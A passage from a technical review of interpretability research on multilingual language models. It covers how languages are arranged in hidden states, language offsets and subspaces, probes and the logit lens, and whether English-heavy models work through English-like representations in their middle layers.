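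How scores are combined across layers makes an even bigger difference. Languages are furthest apart in the first and last layers, so averaging a score over all layers lowers it, while taking the best layer raises it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average MEXA score over 116 languages on FLORES-200 was 0.40 with the mean over layers and 0.65 with the maximum. On the Bible, the scores were 0.21 and 0.42. Averaging left many low-resource languages near zero, while the maximum tended to overestimate them on harder tests.

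Whether scores are averaged over layers or taken from the best layer can change which model ranks higher. Averaged over layers, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.51 on FLORES-200 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.41. At their best layers, Llama scored 0.77 and Gemma 0.72.

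## What form do the differences take inside a model?

A single score can measure the distance between Spanish and Chinese hidden states, but it doesn't show what change would bring them together. The simplest possibility is that each language's hidden states form a cloud of the same shape in a different place, so adding one vector would move the Spanish states onto the Chinese ones. Chang and colleagues tested this on XLM-R and found that it held fairly well in the middle layers. Much of the later work on decoder models starts from their result.

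### One subspace per language

Chang and colleagues used ordinary web text in 88 languages, not translations. For nearly every language, they ran 512 passages of 512 tokens through the model and kept the hidden state of every token, which gave about 262,000 vectors per language at each layer.

Chang and colleagues described each language's cloud of hidden states by an affine subspace, a flat surface that can lie anywhere in the space. The language mean $\mu_A$ sets the surface's position, and the $k$ directions in which the hidden states vary most set its tilt. Singular value decomposition finds these directions in order. The first is the direction of greatest variation around the mean, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. The researchers kept enough directions to cover a fixed share of the variance. The median subspace had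 335 dimensions, less than half of the 768 available.

To test whether a subspace holds what the model needs, they projected hidden states onto it:

$$\text{Proj}_A(x)=V_AV_A^{\top}(x-\mu_A)+\mu_A$$

The columns of $V_A$ are the $k$ directions. The formula subtracts the language mean, keeps only the part along those directions, and adds the mean back. The projected hidden state has the language's average value in every other direction. For example, if the English mean is (0, 0, 5) and English varies only in the first two numbers, projecting (1, 2, 9) gives (1, 2, 5).

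They then let the model carry on from the projected hidden states and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it as uncertain as it is. Projecting a language's text onto its own subspace raised perplexity only slightly, so the discarded directions mattered little. Projecting it onto another language's subspace raised perplexity a lot. That could mean that the other language's directions are wrong for the text, or only that its mean is far away. To tell these apart, Chang and colleagues kept the other language's directions but passed them through the text's own mean:

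$$\text{Proj}_{B,\mu_A}(x)=V_BV_B^{\top}(x-\mu_A)+\mu_A$$

Most of the damage from using Spanish directions for French text disappeared when the text stayed centred on the French mean, particularly in the middle layers. The mean accounted for a growing share of the damage in deeper layers.

The covariance distance, which ignores the means, supported the same conclusion. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance between two languages was equivalent to either a rotation of less than five degrees or a stretch or squeeze by a factor of less than 1.6, each of which alone would account for the whole distance. The rotation sounds much smaller than the stretch, since a factor of 1.6 in length is a factor of about 2.6 in variance. But a small rotation can produce a large distance because the clouds are long in some directions and very thin in others. The languages' clouds seem similar in shape, but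 not identical.

The sample is also skewed towards similar languages. Of the 88 languages, 52 are Indo-European, two are African and none is Native American, so Chang and colleagues warn that their results may overestimate how alike languages are.

### Changing the language of the predictions

If the means encode language, moving hidden states from one language's mean to another's should change the language of the model's predictions. Chang and colleagues tested this by counting tokens. They defined a language's vocabulary as the tokens that occur at least once per million in its web text, excluding 945 tokens that nearly all the languages share, mostly punctuation, numbers and short letter sequences.

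The researchers moved the hidden states at one layer to the target language's mean by adding $\mu_B-\mu_A$, then projected them onto the target language's subspace. Averaged over layers and language pairs, this raised the share of predicted tokens that belonged to the target language's vocabulary from 10% to 47%, and lowered the share that belonged to the input language's vocabulary from 75% to 21%. The target language's share was 10% even without the intervention because vocabularies overlap.

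Adding the difference between the means produced a substantial rise on its own, but not to 47%. Projection alone produced about the same rise. Chang and colleagues suggest that representations vary a lot along some directions in the original language but hardly at all in the target. A shift leaves that variation in place, where it acts as noise, while projection replaces it with the target's average.

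This is good evidence that the means affect the output and don't just correlate with language. It is weaker evidence that the content is preserved, because the test counted any German token as a success, even if it was the wrong word. Results varied widely between language pairs.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) applies a similar idea to decoder models. It finds the few positions in the vector where the English mean and another language's mean differ most at the last layer. To switch the output language, it overwrites only those positions at a middle layer with scaled values from the target language's mean. Like Chang and colleagues' projection, this replaces values instead of shifting them.

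### Language-sensitive and language-neutral axes

An axis is language-sensitive if knowing a hidden state's position along it helps a lot in identifying the text's language, and language-neutral if it helps little. In this report's first toy example, where Portuguese was English shifted by 10, the first number was language-sensitive and the second was language-neutral.

Chang and colleagues looked for both kinds with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the axes along which given groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. When the groups were languages, projecting hidden states from layers 5 to 9 onto the axes found at layer 8 gave nearly the same map each time. The language signal therefore seems to change little in the middle of the network, while the layers change other parts of the hidden states.

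Along axes that separated nouns, verbs and adjectives, hidden states clustered by part of speech regardless of language. XLM-R never receives part-of-speech labels, so it must have learned in training to represent nouns similarly across languages. Hidden states also formed spirals and rings along axes for a token's position in the text. These axes were language-neutral too, which is less surprising because XLM-R starts by adding the same position vectors to the tokens of every language.

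Along some language-sensitive axes, two languages have different means but a similar spread, so the difference is a plain offset. Along others, one language varies a great deal and the other barely at all, and adding a vector cannot correct that difference. Chang and colleagues point out that an axis could also look language-neutral and still encode one feature in English and a different one in Thai. They tried to avoid this problem by testing features they could name, such as being a noun.

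The dispute over whether the middle layers are "shared" or "language-specific" can be seen partly as one about which axes to examine. A single strongly language-sensitive axis is enough to keep two languages' representations from overlapping in the full space, even if they are distributed similarly along hundreds of other axes. Chang and colleagues likewise find that languages don't directly occupy one shared space, and that the common part appears only after projection onto the right axes.

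### Families and scripts

Along XLM-R's language-sensitive axes, Chang and colleagues also found that languages grouped loosely by family in the middle layers. In the early layers and the last one, which are closer to the actual tokens, the languages grouped more by script.

Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, tested how much of the Indo-European family tree can be recovered from hidden states. They estimated the distribution of hidden states for each of 38 languages in twelve models, measured how much each pair of distributions differed, and repeatedly merged the closest groups to build a tree. They compared the result with a tree that other researchers had built from related words. XLM-R's tree separated the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages from one another. It also grouped the Slavic languages together, but with the two Baltic languages among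 them.

Slavic languages written in Cyrillic clustered separately from those written in Latin letters, so script had an effect. But Hindi and Urdu, which use different scripts, clustered together, and Persian was closer to the languages of northern India than to Arabic, whose script it shares. Relatedness seems to matter more than script. Some groupings were wrong, such as a recurring pairing of Greek with Welsh that Rakshit and colleagues can't explain. Most of their models are several years old. They also averaged over all layers, so the tree doesn't show where in a model the families form.

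The match with family trees is looser in newer models. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) compared 15 languages in Llama 3 and Mistral by how many neurons they activate in common. Overlap was high within families, but this pattern did not hold for pairs of a high-resource and a low-resource language, probably because of the training data.

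Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied the relations between languages in three decoder models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They worked mainly with the output vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. To get a direction from English to French, they took pairs of single-token translations, subtracted the English word's vector from the French word's, and averaged the differences. They did this for every pair of eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, which gave 28 directions.

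They compared these directions with an adjusted dot product,

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle=\gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma'$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the vocabulary vectors. Its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot, which could otherwise make unrelated directions look similar. Most directions with no language in common came out nearly perpendicular. Directions that share a language overlap for a simple reason: English to French and English to German both lead away from English. The remaining exceptions mostly followed linguistic similarity, though a few had other causes. Directions involving German, for instance, overlapped with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns.

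Within each family, the four languages formed the corners of a tetrahedron, with more similar languages closer together. The tetrahedron isn't much evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form one. Near-perpendicular directions are also common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge. The directions that are not near-perpendicular matter more, because chance would not make them match how closely the languages are related. Marinov and colleagues describe languages as "neither fully independent nor fully entangled", so pushing a model towards Spanish may also affect Portuguese. Adding a direction shifted the odds of individual tokens as expected, but gave little control over generated text. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so the study can't show what happens between scripts.

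### Reading the language from a decoder's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. If a linear probe can identify the language, some direction in the hidden states separates that language from the others. In *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained probes at every layer of six decoder models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to distinguish English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. Right after the embedding layer, accuracy rose by 73.5 to 80.7 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1, it rose from 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing, to 99.8%.

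Kim and Lee's probe can identify the language from the first layer on. The jump in its accuracy at that layer probably reflects the choice of token more than anything special about the layer. The probe uses only the hidden state of the last token, which before the first layer is just the token's embedding. The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, which doesn't help tell French from German. In the first layer, attention brings in information from the other words for the first time.

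A linear probe can also usually identify a sentence's language. In five of the six models, its average accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of a more flexible nonlinear probe. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The earlier version of the study, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), reports average accuracies for that model of 85.5% with the linear probe and 89.9% with the nonlinear one. At the model's last layer, the linear probe recognised only 59% of the Chinese sentences.

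Telling five widely used languages apart is an easy test. Martins and Dunn trained a linear classifier to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in, using the sentence's average hidden state in Llama 3.2 1B. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.91 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at every other layer. Script explains some of the variation between languages. Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, scored almost 1.00, while Hindi scored about 0.76 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari.

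*CLaS-Bench* (2026) appears to disagree. It found that the language vectors in Llama 3.1 8B became steadily less similar to each other with depth and differed most in layers 22 to 32, and it concludes that early layers encode language-agnostic features. That doesn't follow, because Kim and Lee could read the language almost perfectly at the first layer of the same model's base version. A language signal can be easy to read even if it is a small part of the vector, and its size or distinctness may be what grows with depth. High probe accuracy is therefore a weak test of the offset picture, since many other arrangements would also produce it.

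### More than an offset

Libovický and colleagues hypothesized that languages differ by a pure offset, so that a sentence's representation is the sum of a language vector and a meaning vector. This predicts not only that a sentence's language can be identified from its representation, but also that the representations of each language form a cloud of the same shape. The difference between an English sentence and its Thai translation should be the same vector for every sentence. Once the language means are made equal, nothing should distinguish the languages, and a classifier trained on English should work just as well on Thai.

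Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested the last prediction on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained probes in one language to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", and applied them to other languages. Even at the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where transfer was best, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English questions to 79% on Khmer ones.

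Xiao and colleagues closed much of the gap between same-language and cross-language accuracy by adding the difference between the two languages' mean hidden states, so decoder models have this offset too. A full linear map, which can also rotate and stretch the hidden states, closed nearly all of the rest. They fitted both adjustments on separate training questions. In Libovický and colleagues' retrieval experiments with XLM-R, the mean shift also helped and the linear map helped more.

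The clouds also differ in shape. Xiao and colleagues computed the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions that share a cloud's variance. It was 26 for English questions and 16 for the same questions in Khmer. So English varies along directions in which Khmer barely does, as with the second kind of language-sensitive axis in XLM-R, and shifting the Khmer cloud can't add that variation.

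Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested the second and third predictions directly. They gave four decoder models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same maths problems in eleven languages and subtracted each problem's hidden state in one language from its hidden state in another. They measured what share of the squared length of these differences lay in the ten-dimensional space spanned by the differences between language means. If languages differed only by a constant offset, this share would be 100%.

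The share of the differences captured by the language means was lowest in the middle of each model, at 51% to 67% of its depth. For new problems from MATH, the collection of competition questions used to compute the means, the minimum share was between 42% and 59%, depending on the model. For grade-school problems from MGSM, it was between 24% and 45%. The test favors the offset, because the ten dimensions cover the offsets between all pairs of languages, not just the relevant pair. In two of the four models, the ten directions of greatest variance, found without language labels, captured more of the MGSM differences than the language means did.

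This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' results. Those results concern whole clouds, so, as in Case B, they can't show whether translations match. The middle layers may do worst here because the languages are closest together there, so the constant part of the difference is probably small and the part that varies from sentence to sentence matters more.

Punglia and colleagues then removed the ten dimensions and trained new probes on what was left. The probes still identified the language of MGSM problems correctly more than 99.7% of the time, against about 9% for guessing. A linear probe can do this only if the language means still differ in some direction. But removal at full strength had made the means identical for the MATH problems, so the remaining differences must be specific to the MGSM problems. This suggests that a language's offset depends partly on the kind of text.

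A strange result from Martins and Dunn suggests the same thing. When they tested sentences from the news against the language centres from their European Parliament test, 97% of the clearly Portuguese sentences were nearest the French centre at the last layer. They give this result little weight. The difference in the type of text is the most likely explanation, but it is not certain.

For single words it is possible to divide the differences up exactly. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, took 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "dog", in 135 languages and ran the words through the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. The hidden state for each word is written as

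$$e_{c,\ell}=\bar{e}+\mu_c+s_\ell+\epsilon_{c,\ell}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the overall mean, $\mu_c$ depends only on the concept, $s_\ell$ is the language's offset, and $\epsilon_{c,\ell}$ is whatever is left over. Mathewson did this for words on their own and for words inserted into an English sentence, "I saw a {word} near the river."

| Share of variance | Word alone | Word in an English sentence |
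|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language offset | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Left over | 29.6% | 31.8% |

For words on their own, the distance between different concepts was 1.15 times the distance between translations of the same concept. Removing the offset by subtracting each language's mean raised the ratio to 2.46. Even so, the leftover part is larger than the offset. A word differs from its translations only through these two terms, and the offset accounts for 25.7 of their combined 55.3 points, or 46%. That is close to Punglia and colleagues' figures, although the models and methods have little in common. Some of the leftover part comes from ambiguous words, such as "bark", rather than from the model, but a model trained to translate probably fits the offset picture better than most.

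The offset also shrinks to 3.8% when the surrounding words are English, so much of it must come from the context rather than the word itself. Martins and Dunn saw a similar effect with sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". Putting a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before them changed their hidden states, and the French sentence changed them most. A language vector averaged over one kind of text may therefore fit another kind poorly, especially text that mixes languages.

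## Do models convert other languages into English in their middle layers?

A tool called the logit lens turns a single hidden state into words, which hint at what the state expresses. Measuring the distance between a Chinese hidden state and an English one doesn't reveal this. In models trained mostly on English text, the words from the middle layers are often English, even when the input and output are both in other languages. These models seem to represent much of the content in a form that languages share, and that form lies closer to English words than to the words of other languages. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger one, which many people have drawn, that such models "think in English".

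### The logit lens, step by step

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens in 2020. It depends on two facts about decoder models. The hidden states of all layers have the same length, and each layer adds something to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. A middle-layer hidden state is therefore a kind of draft of the last one, which the model turns into a prediction. The logit lens turns the draft into a prediction too:

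1. Run the model on a prompt and take the last token's hidden state $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$.
2. Rescale it in the way the model rescales the last layer's hidden states.
3. Turn it into token scores, called logits, and then into probabilities, just as the model does after its last layer, with the output matrix $U$ and softmax:

$$p_\ell(t)=\operatorname{softmax}(U h_\ell)_t$$

Repeating this at every layer shows which next word the model would choose if it stopped there, and it requires no training. But the model never uses its middle-layer hidden states this way, so the result may leave out most of what they contain.

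Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "flower" with the output vector (1, 0, 0) and its Chinese translation "花" with (0, 1, 0). When the model processes a Chinese text, the hidden state at a middle layer is (2, 1, 9). The scores are 2 and 1, so the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 73%. The 9 affects neither score, although it accounts for 94% of the vector's squared length. It might mark the text as Chinese, and later layers could use it to choose "花".

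### English words inside Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used prompts with one obvious next word. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, so the correct next word was "花". In another, the model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence, and in a third it had to repeat a Chinese word. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens in both Chinese and English translation, so they could read both probabilities directly. They also ran the tasks in German, French and Russian.

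On the translation and missing-word tasks, all three sizes of Llama 2 showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it later and rose steeply in the last five layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the prediction was close to a random guess over the whole vocabulary up to layer 40. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word was more probable after that.

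In the repetition task, however, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's, or even before it, while German, French and Russian words mostly still came after their English versions. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer is the reason. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones were. The output matrix has no single row for a word split into several tokens, which may be part of the reason the English version comes first.

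They also measured how much of each hidden state the logit lens can pick up. Their "token energy" compares a hidden state $h$ with the output vectors $u_t$ of all the tokens:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\text{average of }\cos^2(h,u_t)\text{ over all tokens }t}{\text{average of }\cos^2(u_s,u_t)\text{ over all pairs }s,t}$$

A typical output vector has an energy of about 1. In the largest model, the energy of the hidden states stayed around 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to 0.3 just as the prediction switched to Chinese. So during the English phase, most of the hidden state pointed in directions that hardly affect the next word, like the 9 in the toy example.

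### Pivot, shared space or separate spaces

These results have at least three possible readings. The pivot reading is that the model translates the input into English, works on it in English, and translates the answer back. The shared-space reading is that the middle layers represent concepts in a form that belongs to no language but lies nearest to English words. The separate-spaces reading is that the model handles each language largely in its own region of the hidden space, and knowledge passes between the regions with difficulty.

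Wendler and colleagues prefer the shared-space reading, mainly because the token energy is low. They describe the middle layers as a "concept space" and think English words lie closer to it because the model saw so much more English in training. English would then be a pivot in the loose sense that the concepts themselves are biased towards it.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shared-space reading into two claims that can be tested separately. The first is that the model shows cross-lingual alignment. The second, which applies only to models with a dominant training language, is that the hidden state for a prompt in another language lies closer to the dominant language's equivalent of the next word than to the actual next word. For example, if a Chinese text begins with the equivalent of "This paper is so hard to", the hidden state in the middle layers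 of an English-dominant model should be closer to the English word "write" than to its Chinese translation.

They tested the first claim on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models: the English-dominant Llama 2 and Llama 3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training languages were fairly balanced. In all four, the models' representations of translations were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

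The second claim also held, but the language depended on the model. On 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, Llama 3 favoured the English next word over the Chinese one from layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, by contrast, the middle-layer hidden states for English text were closer to Chinese words. In BLOOM no language clearly led, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. But BLOOM's result on the first claim was still positive, so languages can share a representation that the logit lens can't decode into any of them. This is evidence against the pivot reading as a general account of multilingual models.

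A smaller experiment supports this. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. They trained a second network to break the model's computation into features, patterns that become active on particular kinds of input, and checked how evenly each feature was active across languages. The most multilingual features were in layers 5 and 6, and the curve across layers looked like those of models trained mostly on English. They conclude that sharing features across languages is a property of the architecture. That may be too strong, since their four-layer models showed no such peak, and all the models they trained were tiny by current standards.

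Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared form affects the output. They added the difference between Llama 3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, and this English vector worked about as well as one from Spanish or Chinese words. In another test, they used an English-derived vector to make the model continue "4=1+" with 2 instead of 3. With a strong enough vector, Llama wrote "2+1" in more than 90% of cases, which completes the sum correctly. Neither intervention should have worked if the English-like states in the middle layers were a by-product with no role in the computation.

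### The case for English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that this picture understates the role of English. Earlier work mostly used prompts with a single correct next word. Schut and colleagues instead had models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then checked for each word whether its English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but words such as "du" and "le" did not.

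This difference between content words and function words held more generally in Llama 3.1 and in Aya-23 35B, a model from Cohere that covers 23 languages. Tests built on nouns could not have found it. The share of words with an English precursor also varied between models. For Mandarin, it was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23. Gemma was the least multilingual of the four and Aya the most. The measure counts only English precursors, so it would not show whether a Dutch word also had a German one.

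Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using vectors from sentences in English or in the output language. The English vectors generally worked best, even for output in other languages. The researchers argue that the source language shouldn't matter in a fully shared space, so the models must choose content words in a space centred on English.

That inference is reasonable, but English vectors might steer better even if the space were shared. A model that knows English best may also have cleaner hidden states for English sentences, so a vector computed from them would contain less noise. Wu and colleagues, however, found English vectors only about as good as those from other languages. Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits the shared-space reading rather well. They mixed the hidden state for "the capital of Canada is" with that of its Dutch translation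 in varying proportions, and accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies of the two languages. The language of the answer could change while the fact stayed the same, although the models tended to answer in English.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement may come partly from the tasks. A model could encode a concept in a shared form and still rely on an English-like form when it chooses the next word of an open-ended sentence.

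### Do larger models keep languages apart?

If smaller models have to economise, they might share one space among all languages, while larger models could afford a separate one for each. Lim and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They used multiple-choice questions from Belebele, multilingual MMLU and a machine-translated test of common sense. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compute the probability of the answer choices as full phrases, once in the language of the question and once in English, with an adjustment for length. They then took the log ratio

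$$\log\frac{p_\ell(\text{answers in the question's language})}{p_\ell(\text{answers in English})}$$

which is above zero when the question's own language leads. If the native answers have a probability of 0.02 and the English ones 0.01, for example, the log ratio is 0.69.

In Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B, the ratio was below zero in the middle layers, so English led there. In Gemma 27B, the native language led from layer 22 onwards, and Qwen 7B and 32B behaved similarly. Lim and colleagues also compared many languages without the logit lens, by plotting the hidden states for 50 Belebele questions in two dimensions. In Gemma 9B, most languages overlapped from layer 18 to layer 38, with Yoruba as an exception. In Gemma 27B, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then split into tight clusters by language.

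Larger models were more accurate despite this apparent separation. But within a model, accuracy tended to be lower in languages where the model relied less on English. On the common-sense test, the correlation between log ratio and accuracy was about −0.9 for all three Qwen models, though it was based on only ten languages. On Belebele, the correlation between log ratio and answer consistency across languages was −0.4 in Qwen 3B, −0.2 in 7B and zero in 32B. Lim and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to store knowledge separately in each language and therefore loses less by not sharing it. They also found that steering towards English helped their smaller models more than their larger ones.

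Their evidence suggests separation in the larger models, but size may not be the cause. Qwen 7B resembled the large models and Gemma 9B resembled the small ones, so the model family matters as well. Wendler and colleagues found an English phase in Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the 70B models that Wu and colleagues tested behaved much like the small ones. A two-dimensional plot can also exaggerate separation because it shows only the directions of greatest variance.

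Research on shared features points in the opposite direction. In a study published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. When the researchers swapped in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. They also measured how many features a paragraph shares with its translation, compared with unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller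 model.

Results for other model families are mixed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that features for toxic text overlap across languages somewhat more in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject–verb agreement, found that larger models had more similar mechanisms across languages in some families, but that similarity barely changed with size in others.

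These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lim and colleagues, because the measures differ. The log ratio depends on which words are easiest to read from a hidden state, while feature overlap depends on whether the model reuses the same internal parts across languages. A larger model that knows more Swahili words could favour them from the middle layers on and still use the same features as it does for English. Similarly, the Claude researchers found mostly multilingual features in the middle layers, but these had stronger direct connections to English output words, which makes English the default output.

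### Three probes of the same hidden state

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested how much the answer depends on the tool by applying three probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. One was the ordinary logit lens, which they call the raw lens.

Another was the tuned lens. For each layer, it learns a matrix $M_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that turn a middle-layer hidden state into a prediction of the last one, and only then applies the output matrix:

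$$p_\ell(t)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(U(M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)_t$$

Middle layers may use different coordinates from the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this, but it is trained to predict the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because, if the model did pass through English on the way to Chinese, a lens trained to predict the Chinese output would hide the English step.

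The Gaussian mixture probe doesn't use words at all. At each layer, Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and described each language's cloud by a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and covariance $\Sigma_A$. A new hidden state then gets a probability for each language according to how well it fits that language's cloud:

$$q(A\mid h)=\frac{\mathcal N(h;\mu_A,\Sigma_A)}{\sum_B \mathcal N(h;\mu_B,\Sigma_B)}$$

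The three can disagree on the toy hidden state (2, 1, 9). Suppose that Chinese hidden states at this layer centre on (2, 1, 9) and English ones on (2, 1, 0), with a spread of 1 in every direction. Suppose also that a large third number usually leads to Chinese output, so the tuned lens has learned to subtract a fifth of the third number from the first and add it to the second. The corrected state is (0.2, 2.8, 9).

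| Probe | What it uses | Result for (2, 1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Scores of the output words | 73% English |
| Tuned lens | Scores after a learned correction | 93% Chinese |
| Gaussian mixture | Position relative to each language's cloud | Almost 100% Chinese |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The raw lens shows the easiest word to read out, the tuned lens shows the most likely eventual output, and the mixture probe shows the kind of text that usually produces such a hidden state.

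The probes' results differed in the same way on real models. Bayazit and colleagues gave models questions in ten languages from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, none of them in English. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from the middle layers and used a classifier to identify their language. In the second half of the layers, the raw lens gave far more probability to English than the other two probes, which favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the mixture probe was widest between 50% and 75% of the way through the model, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1 8B. In Apertus 8B, a Swiss model trained on many languages, the probes gave more similar results, with English playing a small part.

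Bayazit and colleagues had also expected instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, to shift models towards English because its data is often less multilingual. They found little sign of this on any probe.

Before fitting the Gaussians for the mixture probe, Bayazit and colleagues kept only the directions that together held 98% of the variance. The same step made one of Holmström and colleagues' measures overstate mixing, so some of the mixing that the probe found in the early and middle layers of some models could be an artefact. Because nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, the three probes cannot be checked against a correct answer.

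### What survives the critique

Other researchers, using the same method, have replicated the preference of English-heavy models for English words in the middle layers. Bayazit and colleagues found it on controlled translation tasks in Llama 2 7B, where English words kept a high probability even when neither the source nor the target was English. It was weaker in Aya-23 8B and weaker still in Apertus. The preference doesn't come only from the output matrix. In Aya-23, the mixture probe, which doesn't use that matrix, also placed many non-English prompts nearest to English for a stretch of layers. In Llama 2, it placed some nearest to English and some nearest to other languages.

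Exact figures are much less reliable. The 71% that Schut and colleagues report for Gemma 2 27B depends on the raw lens and would probably be lower with another probe. Because the raw lens leans towards English, Lim and colleagues' finding that native languages lead in larger models is more convincing. Their finding that smaller models work mainly in English is less so, since a biased lens would produce the same result.

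The case for a shared space is weakened least, because much of the evidence for it doesn't come from the lens. Translations have similar hidden states even in BLOOM, features overlap across languages in Claude, and vectors from English words alter Chinese text in predictable ways. But the amount of sharing varies. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that mechanisms for grammar transfer better between linguistically similar languages. Simply translating everything into English would not explain this pattern. So languages probably don't all use the shared space equally, and the separate-spaces reading is partly right, especially for languages that are very different from the rest.

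### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, which partly shows the language they work in, but their hidden states may not match that language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the raw lens at the first token of the reasoning and found that Qwen3 moved towards English words at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese did. The lens could not separate Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters, and the paper presents its evidence as only suggestive.

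Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, compared hidden states across languages directly. They used three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had built by training Qwen2.5 on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. They gave the models grade-school maths problems in eleven languages and made them reason in the language of the problem. They cut each chain of reasoning off at several points and computed the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and the hidden state at the same point in the English version.

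Hidden states for high-resource languages, including Chinese and Russian, were more similar to those for English than hidden states for Japanese or Telugu were. Liu and colleagues compared the problems that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts with those it never solved. For German and other high-resource languages, the similarity to English was nearly the same in both groups, apart from a modest gap late in the reasoning. Swahili was less similar to English in both groups. Thai was in between, with hidden states closer to English on the problems the model solved.

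Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning in high-resource languages follows an English-centred path. The similarity doesn't differ between right and wrong answers, which suggests that it isn't just a result of reaching the same number. But these are raw cosines, so part of the ranking could reflect the languages' different baselines. Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank across layers and found very similar curves in every language. That can't show that the path runs through English, because the answers are numerals, which are written the same way in all eleven languages.

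## What in training brings languages together or keeps them apart?

The most obvious reason languages might end up close together in a multilingual model is that they share its parameters. One way to test this is to compare models that have each learned only one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Goldfish, a family of small decoder models. Each model has its own vocabulary and training text, and the non-English text contained at most 0.1% English.

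### Models that learned one language each

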